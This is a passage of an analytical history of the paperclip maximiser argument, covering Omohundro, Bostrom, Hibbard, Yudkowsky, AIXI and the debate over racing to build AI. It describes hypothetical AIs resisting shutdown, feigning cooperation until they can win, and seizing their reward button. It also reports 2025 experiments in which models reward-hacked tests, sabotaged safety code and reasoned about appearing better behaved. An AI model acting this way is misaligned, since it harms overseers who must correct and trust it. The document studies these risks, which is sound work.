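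Steve Omohundro, of the Californian company Self-Aware Systems, offered an argument meant to cover almost any goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) starts with a chess-playing robot, because nobody would expect one to be dangerous, and defines "drives" as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk at the University of Memphis on 3 March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" and would resist being unplugged, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

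His argument begins with a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to stay on. More energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it will try to get them, with no built-in concern about whom it hurts. Better algorithms will help it in every future game, so it will try to improve itself. But a change that slightly altered its goal would also affect every future game, so it will try to understand itself very well before changing anything. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would resist learning to value checkers, because it would then play less chess.

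Omohundro doubted that programmers could prevent the robot from improving itself. If they blocked access to its code, it would look for a way around the barrier. If they made it feel sick at the thought of changing itself, it might build another machine to do the work. His argument assumes that the robot already cares more about winning than about obeying the prohibition.

He also argued that such systems would become more like the ideal agents of economics, which assign a value to every outcome and choose the action with the highest expected value. Circular preferences, by contrast, can be exploited. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in New York, you pay $100 to move to Memphis, $100 to move to Chicago, and $100 to return to New York. You have lost $300, and your preferences would lead you to make the same trips again. Competition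 and natural selection act only against flaws that somebody is already exploiting, but a self-improving machine would look for all its flaws.

The pressure towards consistency may be weaker than this suggests. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with somewhat inconsistent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and that consistency takes effort. A machine might therefore become very capable without becoming a perfect maximiser of anything.

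Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that a machine protects its goal. A peculiar goal might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the machine for having a different goal stored in its memory. A machine might also trim a goal that took up a lot of memory. The third exception came from the researcher Carl Shulman. A machine facing an opponent might give itself a real desire for revenge, even if revenge used up a lot of resources, and then let the opponent inspect it. The opponent would then have good reason not to attack. A paperclip maximiser could do this too, if it expected deterrence to save more paperclips than revenge would waste.

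A machine told to maximise its count of paperclips might not make any. Omohundro's chess-playing robot keeps an internal record of its wins. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can change the number and stop playing. The paperclip maximiser's goal therefore has to refer to paperclips in the world. A machine whose goal referred only to its own counter would pose a different danger, or perhaps none.

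Bostrom's 2012 paper gave these ideas the names that most people now use. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. The word comes from geometry, where you can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other. He made exceptions for very stupid systems, which may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and for minds that urgently want to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

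His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He preferred not to call them drives, because the word suggests an urge. Most people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. He discussed five such means and gave reasons why each might not apply.

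| Means | Use to a paperclip maximiser | When the reason may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | It can make more paperclips later | Another copy can do the work |
| Keeping its goal | A changed goal means fewer paperclips | A changed goal wins a valuable deal |
| Becoming more intelligent | It can make better plans | Good advice is cheaper |
| Improving technology | It gets more from the same metal | Development costs too much |
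| Getting more resources | It has more to turn into paperclips | Rivals already hold them |

The last row matters for the race to build the first superintelligence because Bostrom's predictions of limitless expansion concern a singleton. He admitted that the reasons for expansion become complicated when several superintelligences may exist, in ways nobody fully understood. The full paperclip disaster therefore requires both a bad goal and a winner that can hold off everyone else.

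Asking for a fixed number of paperclips might not prevent the disaster, because it doesn't limit the effort the machine puts in. In 2001 Yudkowsky had thought that an AI might fall idle after finishing such a task. Bostrom considered a machine that had to make 32 paperclips and had made them. It still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, another inspection might bring it to 99.99 per cent, and better instruments could add another fraction. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking carries no penalty and nothing else would serve the machine's goal better, it will keep checking and acquiring the equipment to do so. The designers would also have to penalise effort or let the machine stop once it is sure enough.

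Bostrom also thought that people might learn very little about such a machine's goals from its good behaviour. It might cooperate for years only because cooperation produced more paperclips. Once it expected to make more by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

### Would anything so clever want anything so stupid?

The paperclip maximiser's only standard is the number of paperclips, so it has no basis for finding paperclips pointless. Many people's first reaction to the example is that a superintelligence would see how pointless they are, but that is a human judgement. A machine with some further standard, such as a concern for beauty or for what its makers meant, would not be the machine in the example.

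Critics have a better argument when they deny that intelligence and goals are separate parts that an engineer could combine at will. The two are not separate in people, who are weak-willed, discover what they want by trying things, and develop new interests as they learn. In 2016, a commenter on one of Yudkowsky's posts, who had bet him that AI would not destroy the world, expected the same of real machines. The commenter thought that people would create and raise these machines in a human world, and that the machines would not pursue a single goal in the way Yudkowsky imagined.

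The usual reply is that evolution produced human minds without any neat design, so they are only weak evidence about what an engineer could build. This is enough to defend the possibility of a paperclip maximiser, but it gives less support to the claim that a machine would preserve its goals, which Bostrom had derived from its having a definite top goal. A machine with a jumble of shifting motives might still be indifferent to people, but we could be less sure that it would protect those motives from change.

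Some critics argue that goal preservation counts against the example. To become more capable, a paperclip maximiser must create improved versions of itself, and it cannot be certain that these will keep the goal of making paperclips. A cautious maximiser would therefore stop improving itself, and less cautious machines would overtake it. This is a difficulty for a machine with competitors, but one without them could take centuries to check each change, and it might already be far more powerful than people before the risk to its goal gave it a reason to stop.

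*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) disputes an earlier step in Omohundro's argument. It objects that a program's goals "have no use or meaning whatsoever outside the search space" that its designers gave it. A chess program searches through chess moves, and none of these is "prevent the humans from switching me off", so more computing power will improve its moves without leading it to try to escape.

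The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs, and it usefully corrects the idea that any sufficiently powerful program is dangerous. But Omohundro had defined his systems as ones that act in the world. A robot that can order parts, send messages and plan how to get more games has a search space that includes people and power switches. The objection narrows the range of machines the argument applies to, but that range clearly still includes a paperclip maximiser that builds factories.

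Another hope is that a superintelligence would discover what is morally right and then do it. Yudkowsky believed something like this in 1999. In 2003, Bostrom accepted part of it, writing that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". If moral questions have correct answers that reasoning can reach, the paperclip maximiser could become the leading expert on them and might use that expertise to predict what people will object to.

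In 2012 Bostrom compared this with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action without some desire. On Hume's view, a machine could believe that killing people is wrong without being any more inclined to stop. Many philosophers disagree and think that anyone who fully understands a moral truth must have some motivation to act on it. Bostrom argued that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if they are right. The machine's desire for paperclips might be stronger than its moral motivation, or the machine might lack a faculty needed for full moral understanding and still be superb at planning.

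Bostrom borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that someone can be good at planning without having good sense. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Monday, though when Tuesday arrives he suffers like anyone else. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but said the man could still be excellent at working out how to get what he wants.

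This reply works partly because Bostrom defined intelligence as skill in prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone who thinks real intelligence includes wisdom can reject that definition, but a machine much better than people at planning would be no less dangerous for not being called intelligent.

The machines that people actually build might still discover morality. Another reader of Caplan's blog suggested that a general intelligence might need to model other minds so closely that parts of it became conscious, thought about morality and took over the rest. This is speculative, but it does not rely on a definition. Bostrom's argument does not rule it out, because he claimed only that a superintelligence indifferent to human values is possible.

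### Possible minds and probable ones

Yudkowsky defended the possibility in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008) by asking readers to consider every mind that could be specified in a trillion bits. A trillion bits allow 2 to the power of a trillion different specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. Any one of these minds could be the exception that makes a claim about all of them false, or the example that makes a claim about at least one of them true. He therefore advised people not to say that every mind would do something, or that none would.

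Yudkowsky limited his claim to logically consistent properties, because a large number of possible designs does not make an impossible one possible. Nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a machine that plans brilliantly with the sole aim of making paperclips. That is a good reason to accept that such a mind is conceivable, and a good answer to anyone who feels safe because they think intelligence always brings kindness.

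The paperclip example does not show how likely such a mind is to be built. Engineers do not pick designs at random from all those a trillion bits could specify. They build on what worked before, test it and discard most of what they try. There are enormous numbers of both conceivable paperclip maximisers and conceivable machines that love people, and counting them will not show which kind a laboratory is likely to produce. Bostrom warned in a footnote that his thesis did not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Elsewhere in the paper he said that a simple goal like paperclips would be easier to build in than human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering and needs its own evidence.

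Caplan pressed this point in March 2016. He had asked why people who worry about one catastrophe find it so much more compelling than all the others. Yudkowsky answered with four statements about unFriendly AI and asked which of them Caplan denied:

1. Intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
2. A paperclip maximiser would harm people without hating them, because leaving them alive costs it "foregone paperclips". It would also pretend to be friendly until it was nearly certain of winning.
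3. AIs may become more capable very rapidly, or get very far ahead, or both.
4. Together these make unFriendly AI a critical problem to solve.

Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, though he found the rest of that statement too full of jargon to judge. He agreed with the claim about the paperclip maximiser without elaborating. He rejected the claim about rapid progress and thought that Hanson had won his debate with Yudkowsky about it. He also rejected the conclusion, because "not automatically nice" seemed to him a flimsy reason to worry when no species or group, including humanity, is automatically nice. For the conclusion to follow, he wrote, AIs would need "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He thought this plausible only because many governments would create such AIs on purpose, and that frightened him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

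Caplan was right that something can be safe in practice without being automatically safe. Hardly anyone dies in a lift, for example. But he was too quick to limit the danger to governments that want it. A reader named John pointed out that if a paperclip maximiser behaves as Caplan had agreed it would, people might create a dangerous AI by accident. Another reader, who had spent years repairing faulty software, said that every large program has bugs, and that he had always been able to turn the machine off and restore a backup. In comparing AI with governments, Caplan also assumed that an AI would be about as powerful as one. Much of his calm therefore came from his view that progress would be slow.

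One sceptical reader gave each of the four statements at most a 50 per cent chance of being true, multiplied the probabilities to get about 6 per cent, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. But this calculation is valid only if the statements are independent, and his probabilities were guesses. Even if the figure is right, a 6 per cent chance of losing everything is high.

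In a comment on Caplan's reply, Yudkowsky conceded that "possibility" means nothing here and that "only probabilities matter". He then asked which of three reasons Caplan had for not worrying: that a paperclip maximiser would be harmless even if it were cleverer than people, that it would never become much cleverer, or that nobody was likely to build anything so un-nice except on purpose. The paperclip example is an argument against the first reason, and the dispute with Hanson concerns the second. The example doesn't address the third, because it assumes a machine that already has the goal of making paperclips.

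## How could a well-meaning project end up with such a machine?

Nobody in this debate expected a project to aim for a universe of paperclips, so anyone making the race argument has to explain how well-meaning people could build a machine with no concern for them. Yudkowsky argued about this for years with Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin scientist who wanted governments to regulate AI. Hibbard had proposed a machine that would value human happiness, but Yudkowsky thought such a machine would destroy the world.

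### Teaching a machine to value happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a three-page column for a computer graphics journal, Hibbard (2001) rejected Asimov's laws of robotics because laws are always ambiguous. He pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes" in the rules meant to restrain it. He wanted to give machines the right emotions instead, meaning the values that encourage or discourage behaviour as a creature learns. AI researchers call this reinforcement learning. The machine tries something, receives a numerical reward, and does more of whatever raises the number.

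Under his plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the finished recogniser into a much more intelligent machine as its only source of reward. To earn that reward, the machine would learn to predict what makes people happy and then do it.

Hibbard saw that a crude version, which maximised average happiness, might cause the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people score 8 for happiness and a tenth scores 2, the average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. He preferred the model of a mother, who values each of her children and gives her attention to the one who needs it. He also wanted the machine to have no interests of its own, because people would never understand its thoughts well enough to see how it settled a conflict between its interests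 and theirs.

In May 2003, Hibbard criticised the Singularity Institute's plans in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003). His first complaint was that the Institute ignored politics, and his other three concerned design. The guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without giving a rigorous standard for any of them, so whoever paid for the machine could decide what they meant. A corporation would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power. He also thought the Institute was wrong to base its model of intelligence on Bayesian reasoning (updating beliefs in light of evidence) without grounding it in the senses and in reinforcement learning.

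His remaining point, the strongest, was that *Creating Friendly AI*, as he read it, defined Friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could work out. The AI first had to know most of humanity well enough to separate what people share from what is peculiar to each of them. Until then, something else had to guide its learning, and the document left that to the programmers. Hibbard's own design specified a starting value, which also gave critics something definite to attack. By June 2006, Yudkowsky himself could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct.

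### The tiny smiling faces

That month Yudkowsky was circulating a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which used Hibbard's column as an example of what he called technical failure. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a 2015 critique, quotes his definition, in which code runs exactly as written but does not do what its author thinks it does. Yudkowsky asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If it did, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

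Yudkowsky supported this with a story about the US Army, which he retold at greater length two years later in *Magical Categories*. In that version, researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it sorted the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried it on new pictures and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky had never found an original source and admitted that the story might not be true, but the mistake it describes is possible.

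Hibbard objected on 5 June that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He also thought that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recogniser that was better than any human and would not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person. He was sharper in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), posted on his website, where he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He thought this showed a preference for "drama over reason".

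His third complaint was that Yudkowsky had criticised an old idea of his. In 2004 he had replaced the hard-wired recogniser with two sets of learning processes. The first set would learn to recognise people and their happiness, would be rewarded when people agreed with it, and would never stop learning. The second would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for the human happiness that the first set recognised.

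Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard was treating the goal as something the machine could inspect and reject if it looked wrong. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. A week later he distinguished two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. Any computer can tell a molecular smiley from a smiling child, because the two images contain different pixels. To decide whether both count as smiles, it needs information that is in neither image and must come from its training examples and its way of generalising from them.

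*Magical Categories* shows how little the examples settle. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides all of them into those that belong and those that do not, and the number of ways to do that is

2^(2^65,536)

Each label on a new image rules out half of the concepts that were still possible. A million labels therefore reduce the outer exponent by a million, a tiny change to a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The learner's choice of concept depends almost entirely on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Yudkowsky added that a young AI could not manufacture molecular smileys, so its programmers would have no chance to correct it about them. Once it could, the enormous number of tiny smiles would far outweigh the programmers' frowns.

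Hibbard replied on 15 June that people agree about most classifications, since otherwise they could not understand one another. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify things as they do, and that people all agree a molecular smiley is not a human being. He added that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem that many different algorithms might solve, so the failure of one algorithm did not show that the approach was unsafe.

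### Who was right about the smiles?

Hibbard was right that the molecular smiley is a poor example. Even readers of *Magical Categories* who accepted Yudkowsky's general point disliked it. One of them suggested instead a machine that puts a drug in the water supply to make everybody profoundly content. Another commenter, who according to a later reader was Shane Legg, a future co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal but argued that intelligence requires deep and reliable abstractions. On this view, a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not because it had confused them with happy people.

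That comment removes the contradiction Hibbard complained of, because a machine can understand what people want without having it as a goal. If it acquires its goal early, from a crude recogniser, and its understanding later, it could know that nobody would count molecular smileys as happiness and still keep making them. The danger depends on whether the goal improves along with the rest of the machine's understanding. Hibbard's 2004 design allows the goal to improve, while his 2001 design prevents it because the engineers have fixed the recogniser in place, so Yudkowsky was too hasty to say he saw no relevant difference between them.

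Yudkowsky's better argument against the newer design was that a machine can manufacture agreement too. It might fill space with tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard would reply that the machine can tell a loudspeaker from a person. But Yudkowsky also gave a version where the recogniser makes no mistakes. A machine whose goal was genuine human smiles, and which recognised them as well as Hibbard did, could get more of them by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles and making copies. While it was weak, it would behave well, because it could get smiles only by pleasing people.

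None of this showed that a real machine would go wrong in this way. Many concepts fit the same examples, so the examples alone cannot determine which one a machine will learn. But people also learn what a smile is from few examples, and they seldom form a bizarre idea of it. A machine with a bias similar to theirs might also learn the intended concept. Yudkowsky had established that somebody must ensure that the machine has the right bias, and that greater intelligence would not supply it.

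Hibbard eventually found a fault in his own design. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he admitted that the AI would get the most reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley argument but now called it moot. The fault resembles the case of the permanently smiling faces, because in both the machine changes people instead of helping them. That December the Singularity Institute gave him its prize for the best safety paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and he became a research associate there, according to the list of his writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*.

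### AIXI-tl, a machine that wants only its reward

Yudkowsky chose Hibbard's column partly because the book's editors had asked him to quote particular people, and he wanted a passage from a journal. He would have preferred to use AIXI, which he called a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but explaining it would have taken too much space. In the March 2003 thread about paperclips, he had cited a limited version of this agent, AIXI-tl, as superhumanly effective, hostile and not conscious. AIXI makes a better test than Hibbard's plan because Marcus Hutter had defined it exactly, so nobody could reply that the real version would be different.

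Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, had set out the idea by April 2000. At every step the agent performs an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers all the computer programs that might be generating its environment, and discards any that conflict with what it has seen so far. It trusts short programs more than long ones, giving a program n bits long a weight of 2^−n. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward

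r_k + … + r_m

from the present step, k, to the last one, m.

Suppose that only two programs are left, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the agent treats the first as 80 per cent likely and the second as 20 per cent likely. If pulling a lever would bring a reward of 10 in the first world and nothing in the second, and waiting would bring 4 in the first and 30 in the second, the agent calculates

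lever: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

waiting: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2

and waits. If its next observation contradicts the second program, that program drops out and the lever becomes the better choice.

People appear in this calculation only as part of the environment that produces the reward. An operator might press a button to give the agent up to one point a minute, and give it 0.6 on average. The agent could get a full point every minute if it controlled the button. If a failed attempt to seize the button would leave it with nothing, it should try as soon as its chance of success is above 60 per cent. A more generous operator raises that threshold but cannot raise it above 100 per cent, so an agent that becomes capable enough will eventually try. Once it succeeds, it has a reason to keep people away from the button permanently. The agent would become hostile without any ill feeling, even if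 the operator had rewarded it only for good deeds.

A related result concerns the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent falsify what it observes. According to Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Ring and Orseau showed in 2011 that reinforcement learners will use the box to increase their own reward. Hibbard proposed having the agent value the state of the world, as represented in its learned model, instead of a signal. If the model indicates that people are miserable, the agent gains nothing from a false report that they are happy. This removes the motive for self-deception, but the designers must still choose what the agent should value.

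No one will ever build AIXI itself, because no computer can carry out the calculation. Hutter, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, offers AIXI-tl as the nearest computable substitute. It considers only programs up to a length l and lets each run for a time t, and Hutter argued that it is more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits. The work it has to do is of the order of

t × 2^l

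If l is only 100 bits, enough for about twelve letters of text, there are more than 10³⁰ programs to try. A computer trying a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a review of Hutter's theory, therefore treats AIXI as more of a formal definition than an algorithm.

AIXI-tl therefore cannot be used to predict when a dangerous machine might exist or what it would be made of. It does show that someone can write a complete recipe for acting intelligently that contains no kindness, without intending any harm. Yudkowsky's claim that it would not be conscious is less certain. The recipe describes a search through programs and includes nothing about feelings, but if l were large enough, some of the programs it ran might themselves be minds.

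### A bad instruction or a bad lesson

The dispute over the smiles mixed two kinds of failure that researchers now distinguish. A misspecified goal is one that the designers wrote down or rewarded but that doesn't match what they wanted. Average happiness is an example, since a machine could do what its designers had asked by killing unhappy people. An unintended learned goal arises during training and differs from the one the designers aimed at. In the army story, the researchers had labelled every photograph correctly, but the network learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. It only sorted pictures, but if they had used it to steer a drone in search of tanks, the drone would have searched for clouds instead.

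These failures call for different precautions. Designers who have misspecified a goal need to describe what they want more accurately. If a system has learned the wrong goal, a perfect description may not help, because another goal fits the training examples just as well. Hibbard's plan was open to both failures. It misspecified the goal, because smiles are an imperfect measure of happiness, and a network trained on smiles might also learn to count something that is not a smile.

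In his 2003 paper, Bostrom attributes the outcome to programmers who "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". He does not claim that they asked for paperclips, so the mistake could be a bug rather than a foolish request. Yudkowsky has described a different failure. In December 2018 he wrote on Twitter that his original idea was a superintelligence whose alignment had failed completely, leaving it with a goal that looks random to us. The most efficient way to satisfy that goal happens to be making tiny molecular structures that resemble a paperclip.

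The molecules are small because such a machine would maximise the value it gets from each gram of matter. A paperclip shape made of a thousand carbon atoms would weigh 2 × 10⁻²⁰ grams, so one gram, enough for one ordinary paperclip, would make 50 billion billion of them. If the goal doesn't depend on size and the objects don't need to hold paper, the machine has no reason to make them larger.

It is hard to tell whether Yudkowsky already meant this in March 2003. The smiley-face example shows that by 2006 he was thinking about trained systems that end up with the goal of making molecular trinkets. But in the 2003 thread his example of a hostile machine was AIXI-tl, which is defined to maximise reward. The trouble comes from that definition, not from a strange goal acquired in training. This counts slightly against his later account, though he may have had more than one kind of machine in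 mind.

The editors of LessWrong's wiki sided with Yudkowsky. They retitled the entry "Squiggle Maximizer" and replaced its paperclips with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". In a historical note, they wrote that many people had taken the example to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, when the lesson "originally intended" was about a goal that emerges inside the machine. A later editor changed this to the more cautious claim that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that he intended that lesson. The change was sensible, because the only evidence of his intention is what he said about it fifteen years afterwards.

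One forum user objected that the edits had removed the paperclip maximiser, as people knew it, from the record. The user accepted that "paperclip" might mislead someone who wanted to teach the lesson about squiggles, but thought the older example had its own meaning and lessons. The editors had also moved existing posts to the new heading. LessWrong now lists *Extraterrestrial paperclip maximizers*, written in 2010, as a post about squiggle maximisers. The text of the entry still describes a machine with "one simple goal of maximizing the number of paperclips".

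This is a good objection. Even if Yudkowsky remembers his intention perfectly, that doesn't change what Bostrom wrote, and most people learned Bostrom's version of the example. Two entries would have kept both ideas. The new name does draw attention to the more troubling possibility that a project could avoid every foolish instruction and still end up with a squiggle maximiser.

### Would the goal be random?

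Ben Goertzel had already made an objection that applies to Yudkowsky's comparison with rolling dice. In October 2010 he complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea". He therefore put one together himself in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (Goertzel 2010). In his version, if somebody builds an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design, it will probably take off quickly and then probably become a superhuman system. Its design will be "drawn from the vast majority" of possible minds, which do not fit human values well enough to keep people happy or even keep them around.

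Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from these premises, but he did not accept the premises. One difficulty is the word "drawn", since engineers do not pick minds at random. An AI that has not been proven Friendly is not therefore as bad as a randomly chosen mind, just as a bridge without a mathematical proof of safety is not as bad as a random heap of steel.

The best reply is in *Magical Categories*, which Yudkowsky had published two years earlier, and it does not assume that an AI's goals are drawn at random. Training rules out most possible goals, but only because they perform badly in training. Similarly, a driving test held in daylight fails many bad drivers but can still pass some who cannot see at night. Goertzel could answer that a sensible examiner would also hold tests at night. Yudkowsky's concern was that nobody can safely test in advance how an AI will behave once it is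 powerful enough to do without its makers. Bostrom also warned in 2012 that good behaviour before then might be a pretence.

Experiments can begin to show which goals a trained system tends to learn when several would pass its tests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that contains security flaws, without mentioning them. They then asked it about unrelated subjects. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same.

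Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a failure closer to the one Yudkowsky had in mind. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a model documents that described ways of cheating on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where they knew that cheating would work. One trick made a program exit early with the success signal, so that it seemed to have passed every test. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also behaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they later asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs, and when they asked about its goals, half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was.

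Both kinds of failure occurred here. The tests were a misspecified goal, because a program could pass them without working, and by exploiting them the model learned broader behaviour that its developers did not want. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it went on cheating, but the other bad behaviour largely disappeared. They had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the percentages do not show how often this happens in ordinary training. Hostile answers and occasional sabotage also do not prove that a model has one stable goal that it would pursue for years.

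These results give some support to both Goertzel and Yudkowsky. As Yudkowsky had warned, the models picked up dispositions that their developers had not asked for and that did not follow from the literal content of the training. But the dispositions do not look random. A model that talks of enslaving humanity or hides its intentions resembles the villains in the human writing it learned from much more than it resembles a machine that maximises squiggles.

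## What became of the argument for building it first?

In June 2002 Yudkowsky told Eugene Leitl that a Friendly AI was humanity's closest route to safety, and that there was no reason to assume a capable builder would get it wrong. By the end of the year he had decided to stop. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) remembered looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising that, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone, including him. He concluded that he had to tell people, "I don't know how to do this yet."

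Before that, he had recognised the risk but built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed without complete knowledge, including reasons for tolerating the chance of a fundamental mistake. However good they were, these arguments would not protect anyone if the mistake happened. He also realised that he was "not being graded on a curve". Grading on a curve lets the best student pass however poor the answers are. The race argument had worked in much the same way, by comparing the safety of one's own project with that of the project that would otherwise win. This comparison was not enough, because even the best project in the world could still kill everybody.

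Strictly speaking, this does not refute the race argument. In the invented figures used earlier, a project that rushes has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first. If its AI has a 1 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has none, racing raises the chance of a good outcome from zero to 0.6 per cent. But the project would do far more good by finding out how to raise its 1 per cent to 50. Yudkowsky had decided to work on the chance that the AI would be safe and stop worrying about the chance of finishing first.

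He thought other researchers found this hard to accept because they feared the wrong thing. They could easily imagine opening a newspaper and reading that somebody else had built the AI first, and those who had started companies knew they could run out of money. They found it much harder to imagine that their own mistake could kill six billion people. So when he asked them to delay for safety, they replied that careless projects would beat them. He admitted he used to say the same. It was also embarrassing to tell a conference of AI researchers that he was not ready to write any code.

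This account comes from an essay written six years later, which one reader tried to check against an older message. In that message, dated 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky said he would happily give his ideas for enhancing human intelligence to anyone with at least $100 million a year to spend on them. Nobody was offering, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The reader could not tell whether the message came before or after Yudkowsky's change of mind, but either way Yudkowsky still felt pressed for time that winter. He gave up the idea that time pressure could justify starting before he knew how to finish. In 2008 he told another reader that his past failures had so far kept him from writing code, and that he was preparing for the possibility that somebody else would have to take over from him.

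### Legg's objection

Soon after the essay appeared, a commenter using the name Shane_Legg told Yudkowsky that his new plan was risky too. This was almost certainly the Shane Legg who co-founded DeepMind two years later. Yudkowsky addressed him by his full name, and the site labelled another commenter called Shane "not Legg". Legg made a very similar argument on his own blog the following summer.

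As Legg understood the plan, Yudkowsky would work out an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI. Anyone who waited for the solution was therefore unlikely to build that first AI, which was probably the one that mattered.

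Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was a restriction on which AI designs were acceptable, not a separate module that a team could add or leave out, so research on Friendliness was research on AI. He compared the problem to a "sheer blank wall" that stays the same height however little time the climber has. He believed that people could not see the problem clearly until they stopped thinking about their rivals.

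Legg was unmoved, because Yudkowsky's group was one of many around the world and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most of the AI researchers Legg talked to thought that worrying about safety was nuts, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If one of them was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He advised making the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it.

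Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, denied that this kind of partial effort would help. He thought achieving Friendliness was like guessing a 150-bit secret key when you know only the first 100 bits. Finding another ten at the last minute makes a correct guess about a thousand times more likely, but the chance is still only about one in a trillion. His reason was that human values are complicated and an AI that missed part of them would be a disaster. He thought a plan that really had a 1 per cent chance of working would deserve to be called a Friendly AI design, but that people who merely hoped for the best had no such plan.

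Much depends on whether safety is all or nothing, like a key that either opens a lock or doesn't. Engineers usually make bridges and aircraft safer by degrees, and a commenter called timtyler expected the future to offer a range of better and worse outcomes too. He added that someone who thought the outcome was pass or fail might gamble on passing. The experiments on language models described above support Legg's view a little, since a small change in what researchers told a model during training removed most of its worst behaviour. But that model was much less capable than the machines Nesov had in mind, and its developers could correct it and try again.

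Legg's objection also left room for cooperation. Two years later, a reader suggested that if Yudkowsky finished a theory of Friendliness just as somebody else was finishing an AI, they might be able to combine the two. The Singularity Institute would then not need to build the first superintelligence itself, provided that whoever did was willing to listen.

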